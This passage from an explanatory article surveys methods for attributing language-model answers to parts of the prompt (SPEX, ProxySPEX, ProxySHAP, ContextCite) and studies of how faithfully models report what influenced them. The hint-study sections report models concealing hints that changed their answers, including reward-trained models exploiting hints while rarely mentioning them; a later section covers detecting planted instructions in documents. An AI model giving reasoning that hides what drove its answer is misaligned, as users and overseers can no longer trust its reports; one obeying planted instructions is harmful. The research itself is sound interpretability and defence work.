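f = Σ F(K) × (−1)^(number of features in K that are present),

where F(K) is the strength of the set K. A large F for the set {never, fails} means that the output depends on whether one or both of the words are there. A prompt with 100 features has 2^100 possible sets, but usually only a few have a large F. SPEX chooses its deletions according to an error-correcting code, a scheme designed for recovering messages from noisy signals. It can then work out which sets are strong from the pattern of outputs, without testing each one.

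Kang and colleagues investigated why GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, failed a trick question. A runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model has to label the statement "You should not pull the lever" true or false. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, they found that the combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This fits the explanation that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. Rewording the question without those four words would test this directly.

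SPEX works with up to about 1,000 features, but it requires many runs of the language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features in a prompt with 100 features. The paper's own method needs about a tenth as many. It runs the language model on copies of the prompt with random features deleted, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe the output on the two tasks examined. The explanations predicted the effects of deletions roughly 15% to 25% better than a lasso.

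ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it assumes that features which matter together also matter in smaller groups. In the examples Butler and colleagues checked, more than 80% of the sets made by removing one feature from a strong set were also strong. Two features that follow the XOR rule would break this pattern, and boosted trees may fail to find them, as happened in the simulation by Raskutti and colleagues.

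In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) reduced the error further on 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data. Their method, ProxySHAP, also starts from trees that imitate the model, and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the model. The correction becomes unreliable for larger groups of features. For groups of up to k out of n features, the number of runs should be far above n^(k − 1). A prompt of 100 sentences would need far more than 10,000 runs for groups of up to three sentences, so Thies and colleagues generally recommend leaving the correction out for long prompts. Even ProxySPEX uses about 2,000 runs for 100 features, roughly 60 times as many as ContextCite. That many runs are hard to justify unless an answer is important or the linear model has failed its check.

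### When the model already knows the answer

A model can still use a fact it learned in training after the sentence stating that fact is deleted from the prompt. To test how this affects importance scores, Trinh and colleagues trained models further on documents that contained three of the six passages in each prompt, then compared the rankings before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods they tested, including ContextCite. The extra training may have changed the models in other ways, but scores from three of the methods also fell, as one would expect if the models now relied on the passages less.

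Trinh and colleagues consider it a failure when a passage that supports the answer gets a low score. But if the model gives the same answer without the passage, a low score is the correct result of a removal test. It would be a mistake to conclude from the low score that the passage is irrelevant. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had learned in training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

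A low score does not show that the model ignored the passage. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect where an answer came from. When either the prompt or the model's memory was enough to produce the answer, the model used the prompt 87.1% of the time. A model may therefore read "10" in the staff list when the list is there and recall it from training when the list is missing. Removing the list would then leave the answer unchanged, so the list would get a low score even though the model had used it.

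One alternative is to ask the model where it got its answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what such reports depend on by editing the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text so far. Changing or removing the document's part of the cache after the model had answered never changed its report. Replacing the part for the question and answer with the same part from another run that had identical wording made every eligible report match the other run. The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering. This stored information may well be accurate, but removing the document after the answer cannot test whether it is.

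### Adding a hint and reading the stated reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a second account of what influenced them. Hint studies compare this account with a removal test. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

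Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* did this with six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer in the question's metadata. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

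Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, some released as late as early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Acknowledgment was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for suggestions from the user (53.9%). Three ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgment gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases, so small differences between models mean little.

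Whether a model appears to acknowledge a hint can also depend on whether one reads its reasoning or its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it showed the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment in their answers. That is possible, but answers normally leave out most of the reasoning, so the omission alone is weak evidence of suppression. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only the answer isn't told about the hint.

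These studies show that the reasons a model gives can leave out a feature that changed its answer. They provide less evidence about how the hint worked. A hint might make the model reconsider the question and find a good argument for the suggested answer, so the stated argument would be incomplete but not false. Some answers may also have changed only because the prompt was different. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help measure this. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar control when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the side markers.

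### Influence, support and truth

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. Whether the statement is true is a separate matter again. In the example of the branch office, the model answers "10", and the possibilities include these:

| What the document contains | Does removing it change the answer? | Does it support the answer? | Is the answer true? |
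|---|---|---|---|
| A current staff list with 10 names, and no other source | yes | yes | yes |
| The same list, with a copy in another document | no | yes | yes |
| An old list with 10 names, when 14 people now work there | yes | yes | no |
| "The office has 10 parking spaces", which the model misreads | yes | no | no |
| A planted instruction to answer "10" | yes | no | perhaps |

A citation is usually meant to show that a document supports a statement, but readers may also assume that the document influenced the model's answer. Jain and Vedam cite a finding that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited. Such a citation can still be useful to someone who only wants to check the fact.

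Confusing the two can also distort tests of explanation methods. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX picked out the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a plain list of sentences, while SPEX returns combinations. A more basic problem is that the marks record which sentences support the correct answer, so an accurate explanation would disagree with them if the model had guessed from other sentences.

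Someone looking for planted instructions needs to find text that influences a response without supporting it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents and the model obeyed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about 20 attacks each. In one exception, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and the top-ranked sentence described a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the article had no planted text, so that sentence probably did cause the refusal.

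Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced an answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences alone supported it. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than asking the model to check the answer against all the documents. The check would still accept the answer based on the old staff list, because it compares the answer with the documents rather than with current facts about the office.
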